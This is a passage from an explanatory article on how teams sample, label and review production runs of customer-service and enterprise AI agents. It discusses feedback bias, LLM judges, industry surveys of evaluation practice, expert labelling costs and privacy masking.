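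| Route | What it over-represents | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Nothing systematically | Rare failures, if the sample is small |
| User complaints | Obvious failures and users who often give feedback | Problems that users don't notice or report |
| Transfers to human staff | Requests the agent couldn't finish | False successes |
| Low judge scores | Failures the judge already recognises | Failures that fool the judge |
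| Disagreement between judges, or between a judge and a person | Borderline runs and unclear rules | Mistakes they share |
| Rare topics | Unusual requests | Common failures in ordinary requests |
| Unusually long or slow runs | Complicated requests | Quick mistakes |

Most of these routes could miss the toaster run. It is short, the request is ordinary, the agent didn't transfer the customer, and a judge that relies on the closing message would score it highly. Until the customer checks her order, only a random sample is likely to find it. hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* recommends including some random runs in every batch. It also suggests starting with broad sampling and relying more on targeted methods as the team learns how the agent fails.

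Reviewing only doubtful cases can make the labels less representative over time. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes an agent that helps to audit shipping records. Human auditors still check every case, so labeling takes no extra work. The plan is to gradually stop checking high-confidence cases. The remaining labels would then come mostly from difficult cases, and the agent could look worse even while it improved. The auditors can also see the agent's answer, which may bias their decisions toward it.

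A review queue should also record how each run was selected, so that the team can estimate the agent's success rate from the randomly sampled runs alone.

### Why a thumbs-down is not a verdict

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback on an internal assistant that serves more than 30,000 NVIDIA employees. The assistant received 1,224 ratings in three months, 495 of them negative. At the reported rate of about 2,000 queries a week, that is about one rating for every 20 queries.

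The negative ratings seldom showed what had gone wrong. The team traced 26 of the 495 to queries that the system had sent to the wrong specialist component, and estimated that another 3% came from badly reworded queries. It put the other 91.5% in a category called "other errors". Some users blamed the wrong cause in their comments.

An LLM judge flagged 140 queries as sent to the wrong component, but only 32 of them were. Shukla and colleagues report a 77% detection rate for these errors, but by their own counts that figure is the share of the judge's flags that were false alarms.

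In *Feedback by Design* (2026), participants who used conversational assistants often gave vague instructions such as "improve the flow", and several found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong. Some stopped giving feedback after the assistant failed at basic things more than twice, so missing feedback can mean that a user has given up.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 requests and fails on 1,000. Customers notice 300 of the failures immediately but don't notice the other 700 at first, because the agent's closing message sounds confident. Suppose also that 10% of customers with obvious failures press thumbs-down, as do 1% of those with hidden failures and 0.5% of those with successful runs, who dislike the refund policy. The shop then gets 82 negative ratings. More than half (45) come from successful runs, and only 7 come from hidden failures.

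Customers know what they wanted, but they usually can't see the agent's tool calls or the rules it had to follow. A trained annotator who can see both may still not know what the customer needed, for example that she needed a kettle order cancelled because she had already bought another one. A customer's thumbs-down is therefore a good reason to review a run, but the reviewer should still decide the verdict separately.

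### What teams say they do

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports a survey of 1,340 people in November and December 2025. LangChain sells software for recording and evaluating agents. Most respondents (63%) worked in technology, so the results may not describe other industries well.

| Practice | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Record agent activity in some form | 89% |
| Record individual steps and tool calls | 62% |
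| Run offline tests on fixed sets | 52.4% |
| Evaluate agents during live use | 37.3% |

Many organisations therefore have runs they could label but no fixed tests. More than a third don't record the individual steps of a run, so their annotators couldn't reliably identify the step where it went wrong. Human review (59.8%) was slightly more common than LLM judges (53.3%).

A more independent study found a similar order. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. Most of the researchers work at universities, but some are at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and several technology companies helped fund the study. Among deployed systems, 74% used human evaluation and 52% LLM judges. Only 31 people answered that question, so the 74% could be off by about 15 points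 even if the sample were random, and many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks.

Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers and relied on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. Every team with an LLM judge also used human review. They sent low-confidence cases to experts and checked a random share of the high-confidence ones.

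AI product companies often have no dedicated testing staff. In the *AlphaEval* (2026) survey of 27 such companies, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, 7 had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 17 had little confidence that a model update would improve their product. In *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), a survey by Cleanlab, which sells tools for checking AI output, 42% of regulated firms planned to add human oversight features such as approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of unregulated firms.

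### Expert time, private data and specialist work

In regulated fields with little public data, some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling examples. Teams also said that running the best models costs a negligible amount compared with employing medical professionals or senior engineers. For such work, experts' pay is likely to limit the number of labels long before the cost of an LLM judge does. Zhao and colleagues warn of fatigue and suggest rotating the work among support staff.

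Asking experts for rules instead of individual labels can save their time. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a team that didn't have enough annotators for all its cases. Experts explained each decision step by step, and the team turned their explanations into a program. After the experts helped check the program, the team used it to label past cases. This works only where experts can state the rule and the records contain all the information needed to apply it.

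Protecting private data limits what reviewers can see. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. NVIDIA's policies restricted storing complete pairs of queries and responses, which made it harder to find out why users gave a thumbs-down. Nubank removes or masks identifying details, limits access by role and time, and records who looks at the data. Masking can also hide a mistake. If both of a customer's card numbers become "[card]", a reviewer can't tell whether a refund went to the right one.

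Even with the full log, a reviewer may not know enough to judge the run. NVIDIA's assistant expanded "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning team", which sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that RESS stands for Real Estate and Site Services. Meta's reviewers may need a merchant's delivery rules to tell whether a promise of three-day shipping is true. Luo and Gao also label missing business information separately from agent failures, because a better model can't supply a delivery rule that the merchant never provided.

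Sometimes nobody can tell whether an agent's work is correct when the run ends. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed uses an agent to help clinicians get insurance approval, and learns of errors only through later financial losses or delays for patients. An expert's label on such a run is partly a prediction, so the team should check the label again once the insurer has decided.
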